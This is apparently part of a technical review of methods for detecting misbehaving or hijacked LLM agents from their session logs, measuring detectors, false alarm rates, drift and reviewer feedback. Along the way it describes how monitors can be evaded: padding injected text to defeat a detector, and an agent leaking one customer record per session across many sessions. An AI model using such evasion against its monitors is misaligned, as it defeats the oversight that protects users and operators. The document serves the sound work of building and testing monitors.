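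An agent can fail without any error message, for example by repeating the same steps without making progress or leaving out something the user asked for. Pathak and colleagues tried to detect these failures in two systems, a stock-market assistant and a research and writing assistant. They summarised each session in 16 features, including the number of steps, the number of different tools, the time taken and the amount of text the language model processed.

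The paper gives the number of stock-market sessions as 4,275, which looks like a misprint for 4,725. The 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous sessions it lists add up to 4,725, and combining its 525 requests with three styles of instruction and three language models gives the same total. The research assistant produced 894 sessions, of which 573 were anomalous.

One of the methods they tested, support vector data description (SVDD), trains on normal data only. It encloses the normal sessions in the smallest sphere that fits them well and flags whatever falls outside. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, trains on labelled examples of both kinds. The false positive rates below follow from the published scores:

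| Method | Training data | Recall, stocks | False positive rate, stocks | Recall, research | False positive rate, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled | 97.0% | 0.4% | 98.8% | 12% |
| SVDD | Normal only | 96.3% | 3.3% | 97.7% | 24% |
| Isolation forest | Normal only | 96.8% | 23% | 91.9% | 16% |
| K-means | Unlabelled | 95.4% | 31% | 81.4% | 14% |

Pathak and colleagues stress accuracy, the share of all sessions classified correctly. XGBoost reached 98% on stocks and 95% on research, while SVDD reached 96% and 90%. They conclude that the two perform comparably. But on stocks, SVDD raised about nine false alarms for each one that XGBoost raised. Accuracy barely reflects this difference because most of the test sessions were anomalous. The test set for the research assistant had only 49 normal sessions, so the false positive rates for that assistant are rough estimates.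 Pathak and colleagues also used labels to help choose the settings for every method, including k-means.

The labels made the task easier than it sounds. A session counted as anomalous if it contained an error, left the path that experts expected, or called any agent or tool more than once. Under the last rule, a session was anomalous even if the assistant had only used the same tool to look up two share prices. The features included both the total number of steps and the number of different steps, so a detector could recognise most repeated calls by comparing the two. Step and tool counts were among the most influential features.

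The anomalies that XGBoost missed were mostly short sessions that left the expected path without an error or a repeated call. SVDD also missed all of them. An agent that quietly does something other than its task would leave a similar record, so these few misses are more relevant to misbehaviour than the many loops that both methods caught.

### Tool names or text

Recording the text of every tool call is costly and exposes private data, so it is useful to know how much a detector can learn without it. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared two descriptions of the same calls:

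- **Metadata** consist of the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments. The number shows whether two calls had the same arguments but reveals nothing about their meaning.
- **Content** consists of two lists of 384 numbers, called embeddings, which represent the meaning of the arguments and of the response.

The main data set was RAS-Eval, with 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks changed a tool's input, its output, or both. Zavrak represented each session as a graph of calls, with each call linked to the next one and to any later call that reused part of its response. A neural network learned from labelled sessions to tell attacked graphs from normal ones.

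Zavrak split the sessions into training and test data in two ways. A random split puts sessions of the same task into both parts. In the other split, the test contains only tasks that the detector has never seen. The AUROC depended heavily on this choice:

| Features | Unseen tasks | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

RAS-Eval has only 80 tasks, so a detector trained on a random split can memorise how each one normally looks. If a calendar task normally produces the same arguments and a response of about the same length every time, the detector can recognise an attack because its values differ. This doesn't help with new tasks, so the random split is misleading for agents whose tasks keep changing, but not for an agent that performs the same 80 tasks every day. The figure for metadata on unseen tasks is also imprecise, because it averages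 only three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106.

The information that separated attacked sessions from normal ones was in the text, and the graph added little. On unseen tasks, the best graph network had an AUROC of 0.917, and a plain network without links had 0.896. Zavrak then took the average and maximum of each embedding number over the session, discarding the order of the calls, and gave the result to standard classifiers. XGBoost reached 0.975, and a random forest, another collection of decision trees, reached 0.974.

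Some attacks were still hard to detect. In one run, the best graph network caught 87% of sessions in which the attacker had changed both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of the 57 sessions in which only the inputs had been changed. Replacing one file path with another barely alters the meaning of the text, and the same would be true of changing an email's recipient from Ana to a stranger. On ATBench, where the attacks are more varied and the sessions shorter, the best AUROC was only 0.784, even with a random split.

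The content result of 0.975 may also partly reflect recognition of the language model rather than of the attack. The normal sessions came from eight models, but the attacked ones all came from a single model, glm-4-flash. Zavrak checked that this model could not be identified from metadata but could not rule out that the embeddings captured its writing style.

### What labelled experiments imply for unsupervised detectors

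Zavrak's detectors are supervised, so their results are relevant to unsupervised ones mainly as evidence about the features. If a detector trained on thousands of labelled attacks performs poorly on new tasks using metadata, an unsupervised detector using the same metadata will probably do no better. The good result with content doesn't imply that an unsupervised detector would also do well with it. A supervised detector learns from the labels which of the 768 numbers matter, whereas an unsupervised one has to treat every unusual topic or phrase as a possible sign of misbehaviour.

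Zavrak also tested whether normal sessions could replace some of the labels. A network first learned from unlabelled normal sessions by matching pairs of altered copies of the same graph, in which 20% of the features or links were missing. It then trained on a share of the labelled sessions. A second network trained on the same labels from scratch. These are the AUROCs on unseen tasks:

| Share of labels used | With pre-training on normal sessions | From scratch |
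|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| 5% | 0.556 | 0.707 |
| 10% | 0.686 | 0.800 |
| 50% | 0.914 | 0.929 |
| 100% | 0.939 | 0.944 |

Pre-training never helped, and it considerably hurt performance when labels were scarce. This is evidence only against pre-training as a way to use normal sessions, because Zavrak did not test a detector that simply scores distance from normal behaviour.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested such a detector. They used 660 runs of a customer-service agent for an airline and a shop, and trained the detector on the 64 successful runs. In most of the failures, the agent gave up while the customer's goal was still achievable.

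Their detector uses activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally. If $h_t$ is the list of $d$ activations just before step $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these numbers in successful runs, the score of the step is

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert.$$

A run's score is its highest $z_t$. They compared this with scores based on simpler information:

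| Basis of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the agent's text from that of successful runs | 0.551 |
| Probability of failure according to a reviewing model | 0.433 |

Counting steps worked better than comparing the text, but the link between length and failure was not stable. Failed airline runs had longer transcripts than successful ones, while failed shop runs had slightly shorter ones. The reviewing model, Mistral 24B, was useless because it labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Reviewing models also did poorly in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where false claims of success make up 45% to 48% of failures on the airline and shop tasks.

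In an earlier experiment, the text score had an AUROC of 0.805. A language model played the customer in these tests, and the AUROC fell to 0.547 when Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o in that role with an open model. The activation score hardly changed. A detector that compares text can therefore depend on who writes the customer's messages, and real customers would be more varied than either model.

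These results are compatible with Zavrak's because RAS-Eval attacks alter the text of tool calls, whereas an agent that gives up politely may write much the same text as one that has finished. They do show that distance from normal text can be almost useless when the anomalies to detect aren't specified in advance. The activation score also has a practical drawback, because tool-call logs don't include activations and an organisation that rents its language model from another company usually can't see them.

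### Tests in which attacks are common

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited 11 evaluations of agent detectors, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and Zavrak's system. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data, and none of the evaluations varied this share. The table applies the published error rates to the earlier base rate of 20 in a million:

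| Detector and test | Share of misbehaviour in the test | Recall | False positive rate | Real alerts at 20 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, hospital agent | 50% | 96.3% | 3.3% | 1 in 1,700 |
| SVDD, stock-market assistant | 62% | 96.3% | 3.3% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Trajectory Guard, altered sequences | 46% | 91% | 4.9% | 1 in 2,700 |
| XGBoost on text, RAS-Eval | 86% | 92.7% | 7.1% | 1 in 3,800 |

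These tests are even smaller than ADFA-LD. The largest, Advani's, has 1,000 normal sequences, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false positive rate of 0.3%.

Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions, to measure the effect of a lower attack rate. One simple detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions contained an attack, its precision (the share of alerts that are real) would be only 7.6%. The kind of normal session mattered as much as the attack rate. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary normal sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. At the 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the normal sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Nobody knows how many hard negatives a real log contains, so even a carefully measured false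 positive rate may not hold in use.

### Clues that come from the staging

Attacks staged by researchers can differ from normal sessions in ways that have nothing to do with misbehaviour. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" occurs in 74% of the normal training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, another benchmark, at least one of five fixed phrases occurs in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no normal session. A rule that searches for these phrases has an AUROC of 0.998, but an attacker could evade it just by using other words.

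Such clues may explain why detectors fail when the data change. Abbasi and colleagues tested a word-frequency classifier on AgentDojo. It scored 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo and 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift. None of the five detectors they trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. A reviewing model trained on neither dataset scored 0.930. At an attack rate of 2%, however, only about 10% of its alerts would be real with an open language model, and about 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

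The problem can be worse when normal and abnormal sessions come from different collections. In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a detector on normal sessions only and report high recall with a false positive rate below 1%. It turns each session into a graph and flags the session if the graph is far from every typical pattern of normal behaviour. The normal training sessions come from one collection and the anomalies from three others, so a detector could do well on this test by recognising an unfamiliar collection, without detecting any misbehaviour.

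An attacker can also exploit a pattern that the detector has learned. Attacked sessions in AgentDrift tend to have short tool results, so several detectors treat short results as suspicious. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that carried the attack, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the padded attacks would still have worked on the agent.

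Most of the misbehaviour in these experiments comes from outsiders manipulating the agent, faults inserted by researchers, or accidental failures. The measured recall is therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would detect an agent that misuses its own access, as traitors do among human users, while keeping to its usual tools and order of steps.

Such an agent could also spread the harm over many sessions. It might, for example, send one customer's record to an outside address in each of 400 sessions, each time in a reply that somebody requested. Each session would have three or four ordinary calls, and only the total would be suspicious. The detectors described here score each session separately, and so do the tests, so the tests cannot measure how often such a pattern would go unnoticed.

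## Experiments in which the agent or its tools change

The detectors in the last section were mostly trained and tested on the same version of an agent. Once an agent is in use, its operators edit it, suppliers update its model and tools, and users bring new requests. Any of these changes can make normal sessions differ from the baseline.

### Causes of change and their records

| What changes | Example | Dated record |
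|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier updates the language model | Only if the supplier announces the update |
| Prompt | Somebody rewrites the agent's instructions | Yes, if the operator keeps old versions |
| Set of tools | The operator adds a weather tool | Yes |
| Behaviour of a tool | A search service ranks its results differently | Usually none |
| Documents | The operator refreshes the index that the agent searches | Yes, for the operator's own documents |
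| Tasks | Staff start to ask for travel bookings | The log holds the requests, but a gradual change has no date |
| Memory | The agent rereads notes from earlier sessions | Only if the log includes the notes, which may change in every session |

In *Recursive Governance*, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out that suppliers change models on their own schedule, so a financial institution's agent that passed its checks yesterday may run on a different model today, although nobody at the institution changed anything. They propose an automatic inventory that stores each agent's model version, its tools and a hash of its prompt (a short code that changes whenever the text does). The inventory regularly checks the supplier's system for a change in model version, so it catches only updates that the supplier reports as a new version.

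### Two meanings of "drift"

So far, drift has meant a change in normal behaviour over days or months. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that an agent strays from its task within one session. The paper's program, LivePlan, checks bug-fixing agents for ten kinds of trouble, such as submitting a fix without testing it or repeating the same action in a loop. It needs no baseline, because its rules describe how any bug-fixing session should go. With LivePlan's advice, the share of bugs fixed rose by ten percentage points on average, which is evidence that the advice helps but does not measure how often the rules raise a false alarm.

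Both kinds of drift can occur together. If a model update leads an agent to skip testing in every session, its normal behaviour has changed and each session also departs from the task. An adaptive baseline would eventually treat this as normal, but a fixed rule that requires testing would keep flagging it.

### Adding a tool to a travel planner

Solomon and colleagues tested what happens when an application changes and its detector does not. Their monitor, LumiMAS, logs when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model and every use of a tool. It describes a session in two ways:

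- 35 numbers for each agent's run, including its duration, the amount of text it processed, tool failures and repeated actions
- an embedding of 384 numbers for each output of the language model

For each description, a recurrent network compresses the whole sequence into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. A third network joins the two short lists and does the same with them. All three train on normal sessions only, so they tend to reconstruct unusual sessions badly. If $x_1,\ldots,x_D$ are the numbers that a network receives and $x'_1,\ldots,x'_D$ its reconstruction, the anomaly score is the mean squared error,

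$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

Solomon and colleagues ran seven applications, each with three to five agents, and simulated over 2,000 normal sessions of each. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on 200 labelled sessions, half of them faulty. On another 200 sessions per application, the combined network gave these results:

| Fault | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
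| Instructions hidden in a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Instructions hidden in the user's request | 84% | 24% |
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| False entries in the agents' document store | 61% | 65% |

In the last row, the detector flagged normal sessions more often than faulty ones. The network that used only text did better there, with 71% recall and a 28% false positive rate. LumiMAS can also pass its alerts to a model that reviews them. For one attack that put false information in the user's request, this cut the false positive rate from 27% to 7% but also lowered recall from 90% to 75%.

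Solomon and colleagues tested the effect of changes using an application in which three agents write a seven-day travel guide. In one version, they reworded an agent's description without altering its content. In another, they gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather. They did not retrain the detector for either version.

| Application | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
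|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.0% | 95% | 79.1% | 25% |
| Reworded description | 81.5% | 90% | 76.9% | 27% |
| New weather tool | 55.5% | 100% | 50.2% | 89% |

(The last row is inconsistent. With equal numbers of normal and faulty sessions, its recall and false positive rate imply a precision of 53%. A precision of 50.2% would imply a false positive rate of about 99%.)

Rewording the description made little or no difference. Two more normal sessions in 100 raised an alarm, which is about as much as the result varied between training runs with different random seeds. With the weather tool, 64 more normal sessions in 100 raised an alarm. Recall reached 100% only because the detector flagged almost everything. The factor by which an alert multiplied the odds of a fault fell from 3.8 before the change to 1.1 afterwards.

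The new tool may have affected even sessions that did not use it, because an agent's prompt normally lists the available tools. Adding one therefore lengthens every prompt, and several of the 35 numbers measure prompt length. However, the experiment tested only one change of each kind, in one application. A rewording that altered what the agent does could cause as many false alarms as the new tool.

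Solomon and colleagues recommend retraining the detector after a change of tools but give no results for a retrained detector. Retraining takes about five minutes on a GPU or 68 minutes on a CPU, but it requires a new set of normal sessions, which take much longer to collect.

### Tools that change under the same version number

An operator who adds a weather tool knows when the change happened. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tools change when the operator does nothing. They installed fixed versions of 16 published MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. They then sent read-only test requests, called probes, to 59 tools and repeated them eleven times over 77 days.

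Before comparing two answers, they removed timestamps and other details that always vary. If $f(x_i)$ is a tool's original answer to probe $x_i$, $g(x_i)$ its current answer and $c$ the cleaning step, the distance over $m$ probes is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\bigl(c(f(x_i)),\,c(g(x_i))\bigr),$$

where $d$ is 0 for identical answers and at most 1. Some tools give varying answers anyway, so Chen and colleagues sent every probe three times on the first day. At that point 35 tools always gave the same answer (ten of them always an error), 16 varied, and eight produced only exceptions. A tool counted as changed only if it moved further than it had varied on the first day.

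Seven of the 59 tools changed, and Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of these cases:

- Three weather tools returned new weather data within a day.
- A tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation changed gradually. Its distance was 0.10 after one day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 by day 55. Two other tools on the same server did not change.
- Three tools worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation. The version numbers of the servers were the same, but the servers depend on a library for which the installer could choose among many versions.

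Chen and colleagues excluded three other tools because the changes came from the researchers' own set-up. One of these tools listed an extra folder after somebody renamed a folder on the researchers' machine, a change that an agent's log would also show.

The seven tools belong to four of the 16 servers. Even if the weather server is counted as unchanged, an agent using five of the 16 servers at random would have a 71% chance of depending on at least one that changed within eleven weeks. The 16 are not a random sample, because Chen and colleagues chose servers for their reputation and for having tools that need no login.

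A detector that records only tool names would not detect the new recommendations, but one that compares response text might raise a false alarm for every session that uses them. An adaptive baseline that includes response text could adjust to a change spread over 55 days without raising an alarm.

Chen and colleagues also deliberately replaced tools with copies that had the same descriptions but returned some wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks, yet the benchmark scored every task as a success, so an operator watching only the success rate would have missed the change. When the researchers tested each tool with up to 512 probes before allowing its use, wrong values still reached the agent in nine tasks. These values came from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools works on stored tables of numbers, and every probe requested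 a table that did not exist.

### What a simulated shift can prove

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested a drift monitor on a simulated inventory of 17 agents. The monitor measures how far the embeddings of an agent's recent written reasoning are from those of a baseline of approved sessions. One way to set the threshold is to split the baseline at random and measure the distance between the two halves. With a threshold set this way, the monitor flagged roughly 90% of the highest-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed.

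They attribute these false alarms to sample size. The following example shows how sample size can have this effect. If a measurement varies between sessions with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the averages of $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent sessions has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

The standard error of the difference between two means is 0.09σ for two halves of 250 sessions, but 0.15σ for 50 recent sessions and a baseline of 500, so ordinary variation will often exceed a threshold based on the halves. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj instead set the threshold using random samples drawn from the baseline the same way the monitor samples live sessions. The new threshold produced no alarms for unchanged agents and detected every agent with a simulated shift.

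The simulation is good evidence that the threshold has to match the way the monitor samples. It is much weaker evidence about detection, because researchers can make a simulated shift as large as they like. In the example above, a shift of one σ is almost seven times the noise, and nearly any monitor would detect it. A shift of 0.1σ would be indistinguishable from the noise. Rare misbehaviour causes shifts this small. If one session in 50 is bad and its measurement is 5σ from the average, the average moves by 0.1σ. Detecting a large simulated shift therefore shows that a monitor can detect a wholesale change, such as a new model, but not that it can detect occasional misbehaviour.

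The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. Even if all 17 agents had been unchanged, seeing no false alarms would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 16%. The simulation by Helm and colleagues was a harder test because normal behaviour also changed.

### A separate baseline for each version

Operators can account for the changes they know about by keeping a separate baseline for each combination of model version, prompt and tools. When one of these changes, the detector starts a new baseline and compares new sessions only with others from the same combination. The travel planner's sessions would then no longer count as anomalous for having the weather tool. If the operator later withdraws the tool, the old baseline is still available.

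The cost is that every new version starts with no data. Suppose an agent handles 100 sessions a day, and in a year its operator changes the model four times, the tools 12 times and the prompt 26 times. That makes 42 changes, or one about every nine days, so an average version lasts for about 870 sessions. The methods described so far need the following amounts of data:

| Purpose | Normal sessions needed | Days at 100 sessions a day |
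|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold for a false positive rate of 1% | 99 | 1 |
| Baseline for a highest-risk agent in *Recursive Governance* | 500 | 5 |
| Training set of the size used for LumiMAS | 2,000 | 20 |
| Conformal threshold for a false positive rate of 0.0018% | about 55,600 | 556 |

An average version of the agent would be replaced before LumiMAS had enough sessions to train on. The 500-session baseline would be ready after five days, so the agent would run without a baseline more than half the time. Setting the strictest threshold would take a year and a half.

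Operators can shorten the wait by blending in data from the previous version, much as the Bayes one-step Markov method did for users' commands. Suppose 2% of old sessions sent an email, 4 of the first 50 new ones do, and the old data is given the weight of 200 new sessions. The estimated share is (4 + 0.02 × 200)/(50 + 200), or 3.2%. If 8% of new sessions continue to send an email, the estimate reaches 7.5% after 2,000 new sessions. This works for behaviour that both versions share, but the old data contains no information about tools added since.

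Another way to get data is to run the new version on past tasks before releasing it. This can produce 2,000 sessions in advance, and because the tasks are the same, any differences from the old version cannot come from new kinds of request. The operator has to pay for the extra runs and replace tools that send emails or move money with harmless copies. The sessions also do not show how people will use the new version.

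Many changes do not need a new baseline. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied how to detect outdated skills, which are written procedures that agents reuse. Checking every web address, version number and setting in a skill gave a false positive rate of 40%, because many are only mentioned in passing. The paper's program, SkillGuard, uses a language model to select the details that the procedure depends on, and checks only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases without a relevant change and found 76% of known changes with the best language model. However, 349 of the 599 cases were easy because they had at most a change of formatting. For the 250 harder cases alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the false positive rate.

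An operator can also run the old detector on the first 100 sessions of a new version and count the alerts. When misbehaviour is rare, the share of sessions flagged is close to the false positive rate, so this test needs no labels. In the travel planner, a share near 27% would have been a reason to keep the baseline, and a share near 89% would have been a reason to replace it. The test fails if the new version misbehaves in most sessions, so somebody still has to read a sample of the sessions before the detector learns from them.

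Separate baselines do not help with changes that have no version number. Regular probes can date some of these changes, but a few probes per tool are not enough. Chen and colleagues applied a fixed acceptance rule to their last set of answers, with at most 32 probes per tool, and the rule rejected only three of the seven tools that had changed. Three of the four changed tools it accepted had one probe each. New tasks and accumulated memory are harder to handle, because an agent that adds to its notes in every session would need a new baseline each time.

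## Experiments that add a small number of labels

A detector trained without labels can learn from the verdicts that reviewers reach on its alerts, but most of those verdicts will be "normal".

### Reweighting the detector after each verdict

Das, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, proposed a loop in which an analyst judges the record with the highest anomaly score, the detector adjusts to fit all the verdicts so far, and the analyst then judges the highest-ranked record not yet judged. The aim is to find as many anomalies as possible with a fixed number of verdicts.

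The underlying detector, Loda, has many simple parts. Each part combines a few randomly chosen features into one number and uses a histogram to estimate how common that number is. The negative logarithm of that estimate is the part's surprise. A record's anomaly score is $w\cdot z$, where $z$ lists the surprises and $w$ lists the weights of the parts. On its own, Loda weights all parts equally, and the verdicts change only these weights.

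Suppose a detector scores each event by a weighted sum of two surprise values, one for the time of day and one for the recipients of emails. A night-time backup has values of 8 for time and 1 for recipients, and an email to a stranger has 2 and 6. With equal weights of 0.71, the backup scores 6.4 and the email 5.7, so the analyst sees the backup first and labels it normal. If the detector then changes the weights to 0.6 for time and 0.8 for recipients, the backup scores 5.6 and the email 6.0, so the analyst sees the email next.

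After each verdict, the detector chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac{100}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\max(0,\,q-w\cdot z_i)+\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\max(0,\,w\cdot z_j-q)+\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2+1000\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in N}\max(0,\,w\cdot z_j-w\cdot z_i).$$

Here $A$ contains the records the analyst labelled as anomalies, $N$ contains those labelled as normal, and $q$ is the score that the top 3% of records exceeded under the previous weights. The first two terms push known anomalies above $q$ and known normal records below it. The third term keeps the weights close to the equal weights $w_0$, and the last penalises every normal record that outranks an anomaly.

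Das and colleagues tested the method on eight collections in which 0.9% to 7% of records were anomalies. A simulated analyst who was never wrong gave 60 or 100 verdicts. On every collection, the method found more anomalies than reading down Loda's original ranking. The paper plots the gain as curves but gives no average per verdict. The gain depends on how good the original ranking was. On the Shuttle collection, almost all the top records were already anomalies, so there was little to improve.

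Rarer misbehaviour would give the detector much less to learn from. In the earlier example, 100 alerts contained 0.18 real ones on average, so 100 verdicts would probably all be "normal". The method can still learn from such verdicts alone, by treating the record at the 3% mark as a stand-in anomaly and training the detector to score the dismissed records below it. This removes false alarms similar to those already dismissed, but it gives the detector no examples of misbehaviour.

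*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) extends the method to isolation forests, and *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019) adds a version for streams that also detects drift. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) presents another way to learn from the analyst's verdicts. The original method is still used in astronomy, where *SNAD* (2026) offers it in a software library alongside a newer method, PineForest. Its success there is weak evidence that it would detect intruders, because intruders, unlike stars, try to look normal.

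### A hundred verdicts a day

*AI 2* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) tested a feedback system on three months of logs from an online platform, totalling 3.6 billion lines. The system summarises each user's day in 24 numbers, such as the amount of money spent. Three unsupervised detectors score these summaries, and the system averages their scores. Each day an analyst judges 100 users. Half have the highest average scores, and the other half are those that a random forest, trained on all the verdicts so far, ranks as most likely to be attackers.

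The logs contained 318 known attacks by individual users, including account takeovers and fraud with stolen credit cards. The published weekly rates give these counts for 100 reviews a day:

| Weeks | Known attacks | Found without feedback | Found with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 86 | 11 | 15 |
| 5–8 | 97 | 13 | 44 |
| 9–12 | 135 | 18 | 84 |
| Total | 318 | 42 | 143 |

Feedback more than tripled the number of attacks found, but it helped little at first. In the first four weeks, the system found four extra attacks with 2,800 analyst verdicts, or one per 700. In the last four weeks, it found one per 42. This is probably because the random forest needed examples of attacks, and the first month's verdicts included only 15. When it started with 28 days of older labels, the system found 211 attacks. At two minutes each, all 8,400 verdicts would take 280 hours, so the number of labels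 is small only relative to the size of the log.

Veeramachaneni and colleagues also claim a fivefold reduction in false positives. In the final week, an analyst who reviewed 200 users a day with feedback would have found 33 of 38 attacks, while one who reviewed 1,000 a day without feedback would have found 28. False positives fell because the analyst reviewed a fifth as many users. At 200 users a day, the number of false positives that week is almost the same with feedback (1,367) as without it (1,397), because nearly all the users reviewed are innocent.

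The experiment was a simulation that took its verdicts from the platform's existing attack reports. Unreported attacks counted as normal behaviour, so the recall figures cover only attacks that somebody had already noticed. The test was also easier than the size of the log suggests. The paper mentions hundreds of thousands of active users a day, but the published false positive rates imply that the detectors ranked only about 3,800. Roughly one in 1,000 of those ranked was an attacker, 50 times the base rate in the earlier example.

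### Choosing what to label after a change

When normal behaviour changes, a detector may flag more sessions than anybody can read, as it did when the travel planner gained a weather tool. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, built a system called OWAD that selects a few sessions to label and updates the detector with them. It works with neural networks trained on normal data only, and has four steps:

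1. It converts each score into a rank among old normal sessions, much as a conformal p-value does. A score higher than that of 80% of those sessions becomes 0.8.
2. It compares the ranks of old and new sessions. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, it shuffles the two groups together many times and measures how large the difference is between random groups.
3. If behaviour has changed, it looks for a mixture of old and new sessions whose ranks are distributed like those of the new sessions. The mixture should contain as many old sessions and as few new ones as possible. A person reads the selected new sessions, together with any whose scores fall outside the old range, and removes the misbehaviour.
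4. It retrains the network on the mixture.

Retraining on a few new sessions could make the network forget older behaviour that is still normal. If $L(\theta)$ is the usual training error of a network with parameters $\theta_i$, OWAD therefore minimises

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i \Omega_i\,\bigl(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2.$$

The factor $\Omega_i$ is large if a change in parameter $i$ would strongly affect the network's output for old sessions in the mixture. Parameters with a large $\Omega_i$ stay close to their old values, while the others can change freely. Old sessions that OWAD left out of the mixture have little influence on $\Omega_i$, so the network can forget them.

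Han and colleagues tested OWAD on ten years of network traffic, 58 days of logins and the BGL supercomputer log, with DeepLog as the detector for BGL. They report that OWAD adapted better than full retraining and several other methods, with fewer labels. It also requires a person to approve each new session before it enters the training data, a safeguard that the adaptive baselines described earlier lack.

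However, OWAD selects sessions by score alone. Suppose 50 new sessions have the same score, and 49 of them use a new weather tool while one is a theft. If OWAD selects five of the 50, the reviewer has a 10% chance of reading the theft, though an unread theft stays out of the training data.

### Labels from invented faults

Pre-training on unlabelled sessions did not reduce the number of labels that Zavrak's agent detector needed. Researchers can instead create labels by adding errors to existing sessions. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 34,436 agent sessions that a language model had judged sound. They altered one step in each session and had a language model continue from there as if the error had happened. This worked for 31,742 sessions, which together with their originals form a dataset of 63,484. Because the researchers chose which step to alter, they knew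 where each fault began without reading the session.

The faults are of three kinds: the agent fails at its task, takes unnecessary steps, or continues when it should have stopped. People checked 500 of the labels and agreed with the kind of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its position in 94.5%.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to say whether a session is faulty and where the fault begins:

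| Model | Precision | Recall | Fault located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |

A model counts as locating a fault only if it names the right step and roughly describes that step's content. Liu and colleagues added the second condition after finding that models could name the right step up to 71.5% of the time, often by guessing. TrajAD's training data included no tasks in a simulated physical environment, but it detected faults in such tasks almost as well as a model trained on them. However, it located only 38% of the faults, compared with 53% for the other model.

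Half of the test sessions are faulty, so TrajAD's precision of 83% implies that it flags about 17% of normal sessions. If 20 sessions in a million were faulty, about one alert in 10,000 would be real.

A detector trained on invented faults may miss other kinds. All three kinds of fault are failures of competence. An agent that emails customer records to the wrong person, but takes the usual number of steps and stops on time, shows none of them. The language model that continued the altered sessions may also write differently from the agents in the originals, so TrajAD could have learned to recognise its style instead of the faults. The test on a new domain does not rule this out, because the faulty sessions there came from the same procedure.

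### Users who mark alerts as true or false

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a coding-agent monitor that learns from its users. It compares each user request with short descriptions of good and bad working habits, such as "I hardcode the API key into the file", and raises an alert if the request is closer to the bad ones. The monitor doesn't examine tool calls, so its results don't show whether this method can detect misbehaviour in them.

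The user can mark an alert as true or false. Each false alarm multiplies the weight of the matching description of a bad habit by 0.7, and each true alert multiplies it by 1.1, within limits of 0.05 and 2. A description therefore keeps its weight only if at least about 79% of its alerts are true. Nine consecutive false alarms would reduce a description's weight from 1 to the minimum, even if it describes something rare and serious. The monitor provides some protection by adopting new weights only if they improve its AUROC on a set of test requests.

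Nobody has yet measured how much this feedback helps. Wang makes a theoretical estimate that asking users about borderline alerts would cut the number of labels needed tenfold. Wang's abstract reports an AUROC of 0.83 on new requests, but the section on that test lists the figures as still to come.

### What reviewers never read

Reviewers who read only the highest-scoring sessions learn nothing about misbehaviour that scores low. Suppose one company has no low-scoring misbehaviour and another has 50 cases a day, but their top 100 sessions look alike. The reviewers' verdicts will also look alike, even after years of review, so training a detector on them cannot show which company has the misbehaviour.

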